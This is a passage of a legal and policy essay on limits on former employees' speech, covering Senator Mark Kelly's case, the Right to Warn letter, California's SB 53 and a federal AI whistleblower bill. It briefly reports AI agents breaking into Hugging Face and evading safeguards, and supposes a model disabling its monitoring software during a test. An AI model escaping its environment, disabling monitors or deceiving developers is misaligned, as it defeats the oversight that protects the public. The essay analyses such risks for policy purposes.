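Judge Florence Pan asked whether retirees had to give up what they had earned by serving their country if they wanted to say such things. Bailey replied that retired officers who do not want the duties of military membership "must give up the benefits", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* (2026). He had a point, since retirees accept continuing duties along with their pay and can resign their commissions. But retired pay, like vested equity, rewards work already done. Making someone surrender it in order to criticise the government looks much like the unconstitutional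 conditions that the judges in McGehee's case said the government may not impose.

Pillard and Pan seemed likely to side with Kelly, while the third judge, Karen Henderson, appeared sympathetic to the government. Pan said the court would probably not decide what test applies to retired service members. It could simply agree with Leon that *Parker* does not settle Kelly's case. The court had expedited the appeal in March, but it was still pending when Murray (2026), in *Hegseth ouster stalls, but Kelly feud goes on*, reported on 12 November that the House of Representatives had shelved an attempt to impeach Hegseth that was based partly on his treatment of Kelly. The court had not ruled by early December.

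### What depends on Kelly's being a senator

Most of Leon's reasoning would cover any retiree. He asked whether *Parker* applies to people who have left active duty, and his answer did not depend on Kelly's job. Janessa Goldbeck, a Marine veteran who leads one of the groups in the former officers' brief, called Kelly "a proxy for the more than two million military retirees in America". States United, a non-profit that represented the officers with Protect Democracy, published the quote.

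Leon added that *Parker* had "even less force" for a member of Congress. He relied on *Bond v. Floyd* (1966), in which the Supreme Court ruled against the Georgia legislature for refusing to seat Julian Bond because of his statements on the Vietnam War. Legislators need wide freedom to take positions on public questions so that voters know their views. Kelly also made claims that an ordinary retiree could not, including one under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which protects members of Congress in their legislative work, and one based on the separation of powers. Leon did not decide either. Kelly's lawyer returned to the separation of powers in May, arguing that the president should not have military authority over a lawmaker whose job includes checking him.

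Shumate drew the opposite conclusion from Kelly's position as a senator. He wrote that any additional rights Kelly has as a senator come from other parts of the Constitution. He also thought that Kelly's seat on the Armed Services Committee gave him "unique sway over the military" and more reason to be careful. But the committee's job is to question how the Pentagon uses its forces, and its members could hardly do that if the defence secretary could punish them for their conclusions.

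The value of a victory for Kelly to other retirees would therefore depend on the grounds the judges chose:

| Ground for upholding the injunction | Who could rely on it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly never urged troops to disobey lawful orders | Retirees who criticise policy or state the law accurately | Whether the military could punish a retiree who urged troops to refuse a particular order |
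| *Parker* does not apply to retirees | All military retirees | Which test applies instead, if the judges do not choose one |
| Legislators need special freedom to speak | Retirees who hold elected office | The rights of nearly everyone else |

A retired sergeant with no seat in Congress would benefit most from a ruling on *Parker* itself. Leon's opinion supports the sergeant's position, but Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Can DOD Limit Retirees’ Speech*) that it is not binding law. Leon also decided only that Kelly was likely to win. Another judge could conclude from the same cases that a retiree who draws military pay still owes the armed forces some restraint.

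## The view that the public must be able to hear warnings from former staff

In the intelligence and military cases, judges mostly asked what a former official still owed the government. A different argument is that the public needs to hear from former staff, and that a private promise of silence, even one made freely, should not prevent this. An AI lab knows how its unreleased systems behave, what its safety tests found and how well its safeguards work, while outsiders know little beyond what the lab publishes.

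### The Right to Warn letter

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) made this argument on 4 June, 18 days after Vox first reported on OpenAI's exit terms. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign the company's exit agreement. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic. Six people signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI, so Nanda was the only current employee to sign by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in AI, endorsed the letter.

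The signatories argued that labs have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and that companies' internal governance could not be relied on to overcome them. They said labs had only weak duties to share safety information with governments and none to share it with anyone else. Until governments supervise the labs effectively, in their view, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But employees' confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that "may be failing to address these issues".

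In their view, whistleblower statutes did not solve the problem, because those statutes focus on illegal activity and no law yet regulated many of the risks that worried them. If a lab's engineers expect a new model to break out of its test environment and managers run the test anyway, an employee who warns a government agency may be unable to name any law that the lab has broken. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) apply this point to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the escape and told the government.

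The signatories asked labs to commit to four principles:

1. A lab will not make or enforce an agreement that forbids criticism over "risk-related concerns", or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to take these concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
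3. It will let current and former employees raise them with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against current or former employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

A lab could accept the first and third principles without exposing any of its research. The fourth is much more demanding, but the signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should first try an adequate anonymous process once a lab has one. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public. A lab that dislikes the fourth principle can therefore reduce its effect by setting up the anonymous process described in the second.

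They did not define "risk-related". The phrase is broad, since their examples range from worsening inequality to human extinction, but all the examples concern what the technology might do. It is therefore less certain that the principles would protect Sofia Liguori, whose main complaint about Google was its choice of military and government customers.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In the second week of September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving the AI industry. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead without acting responsibly. He said the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ..." (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, wrote on X that Coxon was "correct".

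The Anthropic researchers' warnings drew a wider response from politicians than earlier warnings from lab staff had, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Senator Mark Kelly wrote that Washington "needs to wake up and take this seriously". Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, asked the Speaker of the House to call a special session on AI. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, each wrote to OpenAI to ask how its agents had evaded safeguards. By 15 September the two were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

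On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Shares in AI companies fell worldwide two days later. Senate negotiators were meanwhile discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary make AI companies prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and send government auditors to test their products.

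This debate was under way before Coxon resigned. The Hugging Face break-in had already alarmed Congress, and House members had introduced two bills on the most advanced AI systems on 23 July. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, told Reuters in late July that he had been working on legislation "for quite a while". Reuters linked the fall in share prices to the chief executives' statements rather than to Coxon's. His resignation probably widened the group of politicians who felt they had to speak.

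No federal law resulted. President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". The House recessed until after the November elections (McDaniel, 2026, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*). By the end of September, Senate talks on AI safety had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

The episode is still useful evidence about non-disparagement terms because Coxon's best-known statements contained no trade secrets. He gave his opinion of two companies' conduct and described what his colleagues believed. A non-disparagement term would forbid such statements, while a confidentiality term would hardly affect them. Under OpenAI's exit terms of early 2024, a former employee who made the same accusations could have lost all their vested equity. This is only one case, though, and most warnings from lab staff had drawn a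 weaker response.

### Leaks, one-sided accounts and internal channels

Joshua Achiam makes the most serious objection to the letter, that it would invite dangerous leaks and make colleagues trust safety staff less. This objection applies mainly to the fourth principle, which lets former employees judge for themselves whether other routes have failed and how much they need to reveal. The Supreme Court refused to leave a similar judgment to Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer.

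The signatories propose letting an independent expert help with that judgment. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) describes one attempt to offer this help. Karl Koch, a co-author of the paper, runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports people inside AI labs. Its Third Opinion service lets an insider put a question anonymously to independent experts without revealing confidential information. Such advice could stop a mistaken warning or make a sound one more precise. It helps less when the evidence is secret, because the expert cannot assess a test result that the insider is not allowed to describe.

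Critics can also object that the public hears only one side. A former employee may have seen only part of a decision, or may be angry about being dismissed, and the company may be unable to correct her without revealing secrets or personal details. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. She denies the discrimination, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

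But a ban on criticism doesn't give the public a balanced account either, because it leaves only the company's. A lab can answer its critics publicly and sue for defamation if they make damaging false statements. Settling a factual dispute requires someone who can inspect the records, which is a good reason to protect reports to regulators as well as public statements. Coxon's warning was mainly a prediction, which no records could settle. Readers could judge it partly by whether other people in the field agreed, and Hubinger's reply helped them because he had not left.

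Internal channels suit a specific fault that the lab can repair, because the people who receive the complaint understand the system and can act before release, and confidential information stays inside the company. When the letter came out, OpenAI already had an anonymous integrity hotline and had recently formed a Safety and Security Committee, according to The Decoder. But Altman sat on that committee, so anyone worried about his decisions had reason to doubt its independence. By Andreas Kirsch's account, his internal disclosure at Google DeepMind achieved nothing. Internal channels also cannot deal with a race between companies, which was Coxon's subject, because a hotline at Anthropic cannot slow OpenAI down.

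The labs' published promises do little for former staff who want to reveal information. The assurances that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have given about their old terms all concern criticism, so a former researcher who published a confidential test result after every other route had failed could still face a claim for breach of confidentiality. The AI Whistleblower Initiative runs a campaign called Publish Your Policies. Published policies matter particularly to former staff, who may lose access to rules that a lab keeps on its internal network.

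### California's SB 53

California legislators accepted part of the signatories' argument. *Senate Bill No. 53*, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, describes whistleblower protections as one of the "key instruments to increase transparency". It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have done so, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. Staff at other companies may therefore need to know how much computing power their employer has used before they can tell whether the Act helps them.

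The strongest protection goes to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Act counts these events as critical safety incidents:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this causes death, injury or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm.
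- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

LawAI thinks this definition could cover anyone who works on information security, or only part of a lab's safety team, and that courts may have to decide. An earlier version also protected contractors, but legislators removed them, according to a California Assembly analysis of the amendments. Labs often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, so the change excluded some of the people most likely to find it.

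The definition does not mention former employees. They can still argue that the Act protects them, since it forbids a developer to "enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making certain reports. A safety researcher who signs such a contract on joining, or before her last day, is an employee when she signs. The Act also directs courts to interpret it liberally. The lab could reply that she was no longer "responsible" for anything by the time she reported. The text does not settle the question, although former staff had been a central concern of the Right to Warn letter.

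Under the Act, a developer may not make or enforce any rule, policy or contract that stops a covered employee from taking information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her managers or a covered colleague with power to investigate. She must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the Act's transparency rules or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A separate rule forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making reports protected by California's general whistleblower law. Neither rule prohibits non-disparagement terms as such. The Act would bar a lab from using the exit agreement that OpenAI gave departing staff in 2024 to stop a covered employee from going to the attorney general, but not from using it against her for giving a newspaper interview.

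A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
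- escape the control of its developer or user.

A warning that a model will escape its developer's control and cause 30 deaths in one incident falls below the Act's threshold. A warning of 300 deaths in separate incidents over a year may also fall short, as LawAI points out. A warning about a huge cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out may fall short too. The Act also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, which would rule out many objections to military use like those that led researchers to resign from Google DeepMind. A fall in the lab's share price doesn't count as property damage.

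In the earlier example, a researcher found that a lab's model had switched off its monitoring software during an internal test. If the lab had designed the test to provoke that behaviour, the result would not be a critical safety incident. She could still report it to the attorney general, but only if she had reasonable cause to think that this single test revealed a catastrophic risk.

She has another route under the Act. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Developers must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If the lab had publicly denied ever seeing such behaviour, she could report that as a breach of the law. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who does this, whether or not she works on safety. The Act's new duties narrowed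 the gap the letter had complained of, in which warnings about a danger went unprotected because the danger broke no law.

If the lab punishes a covered employee, she can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to the lab's action, the lab must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted anyway. When deciding whether to order temporary protection, a judge must consider whether the lab's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. Labs must also tell covered employees about their rights, for instance in a yearly written notice. The fine for retaliation is up to $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for breaking the transparency rules. LawAI thinks a company with revenue above $500 million would hardly notice the fine, though a lawsuit could cost the company more.

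### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Charles Grassley and five other senators introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. Three of the six sponsors were Republicans and three were Democrats. They were concerned about companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, which has a "chilling effect on current and former employees", according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Grassley's office. The office also reported that 22 groups had written to the responsible committee in support of the bill.

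The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) protects employees, "including a former employee", while SB 53 leaves open whether former staff are covered. It gives independent contractors the same protection. It also bars employers from retaliating in the terms of "employment or post-employment", and "post-employment" could cover a lab that punishes a former researcher through her equity.

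The bill protects people who report security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, or violations of federal law related to AI. It also protects reports of a company's failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI regards this as the bill's most important contribution, because the person need not identify a broken law. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, so the researcher who expected 30 deaths could qualify. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not read it to require a catastrophe.

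Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the bill's words about failing to respond appropriately. They argue that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and that the company could defend itself by pointing to any response at all. For example, a lab that learns its model gives detailed help with making a toxin could add a filter that testers defeat in an afternoon, then argue that it had responded. The bill reduces this problem because it also protects a report of conduct that the person "reasonably believes" to be a violation. Testers who had watched the filter fail would have good grounds for that belief. Someone who left before the lab added the filter might not know how the lab responded, so the wording makes reporting harder for former staff than for current staff.

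Under the bill, no agreement, policy or condition of employment can waive or alter the rights and remedies it creates, and an employer cannot force the person into arbitration first. A former researcher who had promised never to criticise her lab could therefore still claim the bill's protection after reporting a danger to Congress. But the bill does not forbid the lab to ask for the promise. Gitau and colleagues argue that a broad clause may still deter people who are unsure of their rights, and they propose banning terms that someone could "reasonably" understand as restricting protected reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, already has a similar rule for reports made to it. SB 53 is stronger than the federal bill because it forbids developers to adopt such terms for covered employees.

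The remedies fit people who lose their jobs better than people who have already resigned. A successful claimant would get reinstatement and double back pay, but a former employee may not want the job back and may be owed no pay. If the researcher with $1.5 million of vested units reported her old lab to a senator and the lab cancelled them, she would have to rely on the bill's compensatory damages and "any other appropriate remedy". Gitau and colleagues think these probably let people recover vested equity, but they want the bill to mention equity explicitly. They cite self-reported figures suggesting that equity makes up 44 to 57 per cent of Anthropic engineers' pay.

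They also point out that the bill misses outside testers, who often work in partnership with a lab without being employed or paid by it. Staff at METR, which examined OpenAI's records after the Hugging Face break-in, could learn as much about a failure as many employees and still not count as covered persons under the bill.

### The attempts to pass the bill in 2026

The bill had not left its Senate committee by the summer of 2026, so its sponsors looked for other ways to get a vote. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They say the amendment extended protection to contractors, but the 2025 bill already covered them.

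In late September, after Coxon's resignation, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent. This procedure lets the Senate skip the usual debate and voting, but any senator can block it by objecting. Earlier that month, John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, had tried it for a bill requiring developers to build an emergency "kill switch" into advanced AI systems. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked that bill because he thought Congress should understand the technology better first, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

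Grassley's bill has not passed either. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), which does not name anyone who objected. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

Their prospects may improve then. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and many incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what the new majority will do about AI legislation. Having equal numbers of sponsors from each party should help the bill survive the change of control.

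### New York and the Great American AI Act

Even before New York passed the RAISE Act, its law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, AI lab staff there had more protection than Californians. The state's general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects people who report a substantial and specific danger even if no law has been broken. LawAI notes that serious harm to a single person can be enough. At the federal level, Grassley's bill protects reports of federal violations, so a researcher who told officials that her lab was breaking the RAISE Act would have to show a danger to the public to be protected. Gitau and colleagues therefore want the bill to cover state AI laws as well.

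A House proposal could make the state laws less important. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It included its own whistleblower protections, though Sayidali and colleagues considered Grassley's bill the stronger proposal. The two representatives later split the draft into 11 bills, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. They put the safety rules for the largest models into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, which would require companies to publish risk plans, report incidents and accept outside audits. In mid-September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible vote on a combined bill in December.

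Obernolte and Trahan's draft would also have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. Trahan's office said that the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would become federal ones. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress replaced California's reporting duties without an equivalent protection for staff, employees could lose the right to report breaches of those duties, and that right is the part of SB 53 that protects the most people. They would then be worse off than they are now, even if the federal law required stricter audits.

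### Reports to officials and criticism in public

The letter's signatories wanted current and former staff to be able to address the public. Legislators have mostly protected people who speak to officials or managers:

| | Right to Warn letter | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes former staff | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
| Includes contractors | Not stated | No | Yes |
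| Subject of the warning | Any risk-related concern | Catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act's transparency rules | Substantial and specific danger, a breach of federal law, or a security lapse |
| Who may receive it | The board, regulators, an independent body and the public | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and some colleagues | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers and some colleagues |
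| Protects public criticism | Yes | No | No |

Legislators have good reasons to prefer that warnings go to officials rather than the public. An official can ask the company for its records and can keep a dangerous detail secret while dealing with the problem. California's attorney general must consider trade secrets and cybersecurity before passing a report to other parts of government.

Officials who receive a warning may do nothing, or may lack the power to act. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear authority to intervene if a lab has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. Reports from covered employees are also exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary of them, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. A researcher could make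 an accurate report, get no response and have no protection under SB 53 if she then went to a newspaper.

Gitau and colleagues propose protecting people who go public after reporting a problem and seeing no adequate action within a reasonable time. They would also protect anyone who reasonably believes that the danger is serious and imminent, or that using official channels would be futile or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. They would not protect the disclosure of classified information. Their proposal resembles the letter's fourth principle but is more permissive about urgent dangers, which people could make public without trying another channel first. They also present it as an alternative to heavier regulation, because companies could keep innovating if their staff were free to raise the alarm when something went wrong.

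Coxon went straight to the public, and neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill would have protected him for doing so. They also would not protect a researcher who tells an interviewer that her old lab is reckless, although the letter's first principle would. If she tells a reporter only that she signed an exit agreement, even the letter's principles do not clearly protect her, because she has not criticised anyone or described a risk.

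## Whether the government and military cases apply to a private company

The rulings on former intelligence officers and military retirees all concern the American government's limits on speech, whereas AI labs are private companies. People who think a freely signed promise should be kept believe this difference nearly settles the matter, because the First Amendment restrains only the government. People who want the public to hear warnings reply that the public loses the same information whether the government or a company silenced the speaker.

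### When a judge enforces a private promise

Lawyers call government conduct "state action". A lab that dismisses a critic or cancels her equity acts without the government. If it sues her for breaking a non-disparagement term, however, it needs a judge, who is a public official, to order her to pay.

The leading ruling on this problem is the Supreme Court's *Cohen v. Cowles Media Co.* (1991). During the 1982 campaign for governor of Minnesota, a Republican, Dan Cohen, offered reporters from two newspapers court records about the opposing party's candidate for lieutenant governor. One record showed a conviction for shoplifting $6 worth of sewing materials. The reporters promised not to name Cohen, but their editors named him anyway, and his employer fired him the same day. A jury awarded him $200,000 for his losses. Minnesota's highest court overturned the award because it thought enforcing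 the promise would violate the First Amendment.

The US Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. It accepted that a state court's enforcement of a promise is state action. But Minnesota's law on keeping promises applied to everyone, not just the press, so the First Amendment did not forbid its incidental effects on reporting. The Court called any limit on what the newspapers could print "self-imposed", because they had chosen what to promise.

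By that reasoning, a lab can usually enforce a confidentiality term without violating the First Amendment. A non-disparagement term is a slightly harder case. The justices stressed that Cohen wanted money for a lost job, not for an injured reputation, so he was not using the promise to avoid the strict requirements of libel law. A lab that sued a former researcher for calling it reckless would come much closer to avoiding those requirements, since it could not win a defamation case over her opinion. Cohen also asked only for damages, so the justices did not consider a court order forbidding someone to speak.

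These differences give a former employee an argument, but probably not a winning one. In *Powell v. USSEC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, cited Cohen's case for the statement that enforceable non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements are "commonplace".

### Promises made to the government

Judges examine a promise more closely when the government obtained it. Their test comes from a New Hampshire case in which police accused Bernard Rumery of pressing a woman to drop sexual assault charges against his friend. Rumery's lawyer negotiated a deal in which the prosecutor dropped the case and Rumery gave up any right to sue over his arrest, but Rumery sued ten months later.

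In *Newton v. Rumery* (1987), the Supreme Court voted five to four to enforce Rumery's promise not to sue a town and its officials, which he had made in exchange for the dismissal of a criminal charge. The majority held that such a promise is unenforceable if enforcing it would harm a public policy that outweighs the reasons for enforcement in the circumstances. Rumery had an experienced lawyer, who drafted the agreement, and he took three days to consider it. The prosecutor also had a legitimate reason for the deal, which was to spare a witness from testifying. Justice O'Connor, whose vote completed the majority, added that officials relying on such a promise must prove that the person made it voluntarily and that it served the public interest.

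The justices took this balancing test from ordinary contract law, not the Constitution, so a judge can also apply it to a contract with a private company. Rumery had three days to consider his agreement and the Court still enforced it, so a short deadline alone does not invalidate a promise. Departing OpenAI staff had longer, but the company wrote their agreement, while Rumery's own lawyer wrote his.

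Ashley Overbey's case had the opposite outcome. She called 911 to report a burglary and, by her account, Baltimore police officers beat her, tased her and arrested her in her own home. She sued, and the city settled for $63,000. Like 95 per cent of the city's settlements over alleged police misconduct, hers had a non-disparagement clause. She could tell the news media only that the parties had reached a satisfactory settlement, but the city could say what it liked. When the *Baltimore Sun* reported the deal, it quoted a city lawyer's description of her as "hostile" to the police. She replied online to hostile comments from readers, and the city kept half of her money, which left her about $11,000 after she paid her lawyer.

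Two of the three Fourth Circuit judges in *Overbey v. Mayor and City Council of Baltimore* (2019) refused to enforce the non-disparagement clause in Ashley Overbey's settlement with the city. They did not decide whether she had understood the clause, because they thought the public interest was enough to defeat it. The city argued that half the settlement paid for her silence and that she should not keep that half after speaking. The majority found this hard to distinguish from "hush money".

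Judge Quattlebaum dissented, pointing out that Overbey had a lawyer, knew what she would forfeit by speaking and could still criticise the police in general. Her court papers also remained public. The majority replied that people could not learn from public records what it was like to settle with the city. Similarly, a lab's published safety reports may list test results without showing how managers responded to them.

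The majority relied on two public interests, open debate on public issues and mistrust of government power over its critics. The interest in open debate also applies to an AI lab if its products could endanger the public, but the mistrust of government power does not. The judges wrote in a footnote that enforcing an agreement between private parties, as in Cohen's case, is "fundamentally different".

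The Ninth Circuit used Rumery's test to reach a different result in *Powell*. Since 1972, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had required people who settled its cases without admitting wrongdoing to promise not to deny its allegations publicly. If someone broke the promise, the agency could ask a court to reopen the case. The judges upheld the rule in general because it left people free to criticise the agency on everything else, and because reopening a case only returned both sides to where they had been before the settlement.

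The judges also required a "close nexus" between the dispute and the right the person gives up. They contrasted the SEC's rule with an older case in which a couple settled an employment dispute with a school district and promised not to seek office there. The husband later won a seat on the district's board, and the court refused to make him resign. The judges warned that a ban broader than the SEC's, or a permanent one, would raise new questions. They also warned that an agency may not silence people to protect public confidence in its work.

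OpenAI's 2024 exit terms would do badly on this test because they resolved no particular dispute and covered every subject for life. But a company can argue that it has a legitimate interest in its own reputation, whereas the government may not silence people to protect its image. A judge weighing a lab's terms would therefore have more to consider in the employer's favor than the judges in Overbey's case did.

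### Classified secrets and trade secrets

Intelligence officers and lab researchers both get access to secrets by promising to keep them, and a leak by either cannot be undone. The Fourth Circuit distinguished Overbey from the former CIA officer Frank Snepp because he had learned the government's information through a position of trust, while she was describing what had happened to her. A researcher who wants to publish a training method is in a position like Snepp's, but one who wants to describe how her manager treated her is closer to Overbey.

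The comparison is weaker when it comes to how information becomes secret. Judges can check the government's reasons for classifying a passage, but a lab decides for itself what to mark as confidential. Its former staff also have no official reviewer who must answer within a set time or clear harmless passages.

The majority in Snepp's case also relied on a statute when it rejected the dissenters' comparison with a non-compete clause. The comparison fits AI labs much better because they have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy, so their staff's duties should go no further than the employer reasonably needs. This standard supports a lifelong duty to protect a training method that remains secret, but not one to hide everything a person heard at work.

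The intelligence cases offer no support for non-disparagement terms, because they let the CIA remove secrets but not insults.

### Military discipline and a company's authority

A lab needs some authority over its current staff. If a researcher urges colleagues to ignore the rules for handling a dangerous model, her manager has good reason to stop her, much as a commander has good reason to stop an officer who encourages soldiers to disobey.

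The lab loses that authority more completely than the military does. A former researcher has no status like a military retiree's, and Judge Leon thought even that status did not justify limiting Senator Mark Kelly's speech as if he were still serving. She may still own equity, but that usually gives her more reason to question the company's managers, not a duty to obey them.

A lab might answer that its former research chief could still persuade dozens of people to quit or refuse a project. The government made a similar argument about Kelly's influence on troops. The argument is weaker for a company because lab staff, unlike soldiers, may lawfully resign whenever they like.

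None of this makes a non-disparagement term void. A lab claims that former employees must stay silent because they signed a contract, and contracts often bind people after the relationship has ended. The comparison only rebuts the argument that former staff owe silence because they once worked under the lab's orders.

### Retired pay and vested equity

In Kelly's case, the government described its limits on retirees' speech as part of an exchange for their benefits. The Cato Institute replied that this was in effect a fine for speaking and would force millions of retirees, many with little money, to choose between their benefits and their rights. Cato's argument relies on the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which also protected former CIA officer Ralph McGehee's unclassified writing. *Brief of Floyd Abrams as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner* (Abrams, 2026) made a similar argument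 against the SEC's rule.

Vested equity is also a reward for past work, and a researcher's claim is stronger in one respect, since her units carry no continuing legal duty like a retiree's. She may also have more at stake than Overbey did, because Baltimore withheld money it had offered partly in return for silence, whereas OpenAI threatened to take equity its staff had already earned.

However, the doctrine does not apply to a private company. The Supreme Court remarked that if the newspapers had agreed in advance on a sum to pay Cohen for breaking their promise, the payment would clearly have been a cost of getting the story, not a punishment. A lab could likewise describe the loss of equity as the agreed price of speaking.

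Calling the limit on speech self-imposed fits a severance payment fairly well. A researcher who accepts an extra $60,000 for her silence and later returns it to give an interview gives up the money on terms she agreed to. The description fits vested equity poorly if the requirement of silence first appears when she resigns. The newspapers received documents in return for their promise, but she receives nothing she did not already have.

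A lab's position is stronger if the former employee accepted a clear condition when she was hired. Signing early does not make an otherwise invalid government condition enforceable, as McGehee's case showed, but with a private employer, the date and wording of the condition could decide the outcome.

### Lab staff on classified work

Some lab staff may owe secrecy to the government as well as to their employer. Americans who receive a security clearance, including employees of private contractors, sign a lifelong agreement with the government not to disclose classified information. A lab cannot release them from that agreement, so OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to free former staff from non-disparagement terms could not have allowed anyone to discuss classified work.

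Suppose that a researcher with a clearance helps to install her lab's model on a classified military network, then resigns. Three statements she might make would have different consequences:

- If she reveals how the model performed in a classified exercise, she breaks her promise to the government, and probably her promise to the lab too.
- If she reveals an unclassified training method, she breaks only her promise to the lab.
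- If she says that the lab was wrong to accept the contract, and the contract is public, she breaks neither confidentiality promise. She may still break a non-disparagement term.

In the third case, she would have less freedom than a retired CIA officer, because the lab could sue her for criticism that government reviewers would have to allow. Sofia Liguori's criticism of Google's contracts resembled the statement in that case.

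Under the Supreme Court's 2019 decision about public-access television, a military contract does not by itself make a lab a state actor, but the lab may count as one if the government compels its action or acts jointly with it. If the Pentagon required a lab to forbid its staff from criticising a project, the staff could therefore argue that the ban was the government's. Their argument would be much weaker if the lab had written the ban for its own reasons.

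### What judges and legislators can use

None of these rulings requires a judge to strike down a lab's non-disparagement term. Overbey's case binds federal judges only in the Fourth Circuit and concerns a promise to a city. Kelly's case concerns the government's power over military retirees.

A judge could still apply Rumery's test to a lab's contract by asking what the company needed to protect, whether the employee had a real chance to refuse, and how much the public would lose. The Ninth Circuit's idea of a tight fit would help distinguish a promise to keep a training method secret from a lifelong ban on any criticism. Justice O'Connor's view would put the burden of proof on the party relying on the promise, though a judge in a private dispute would need a reason in contract law to adopt it.

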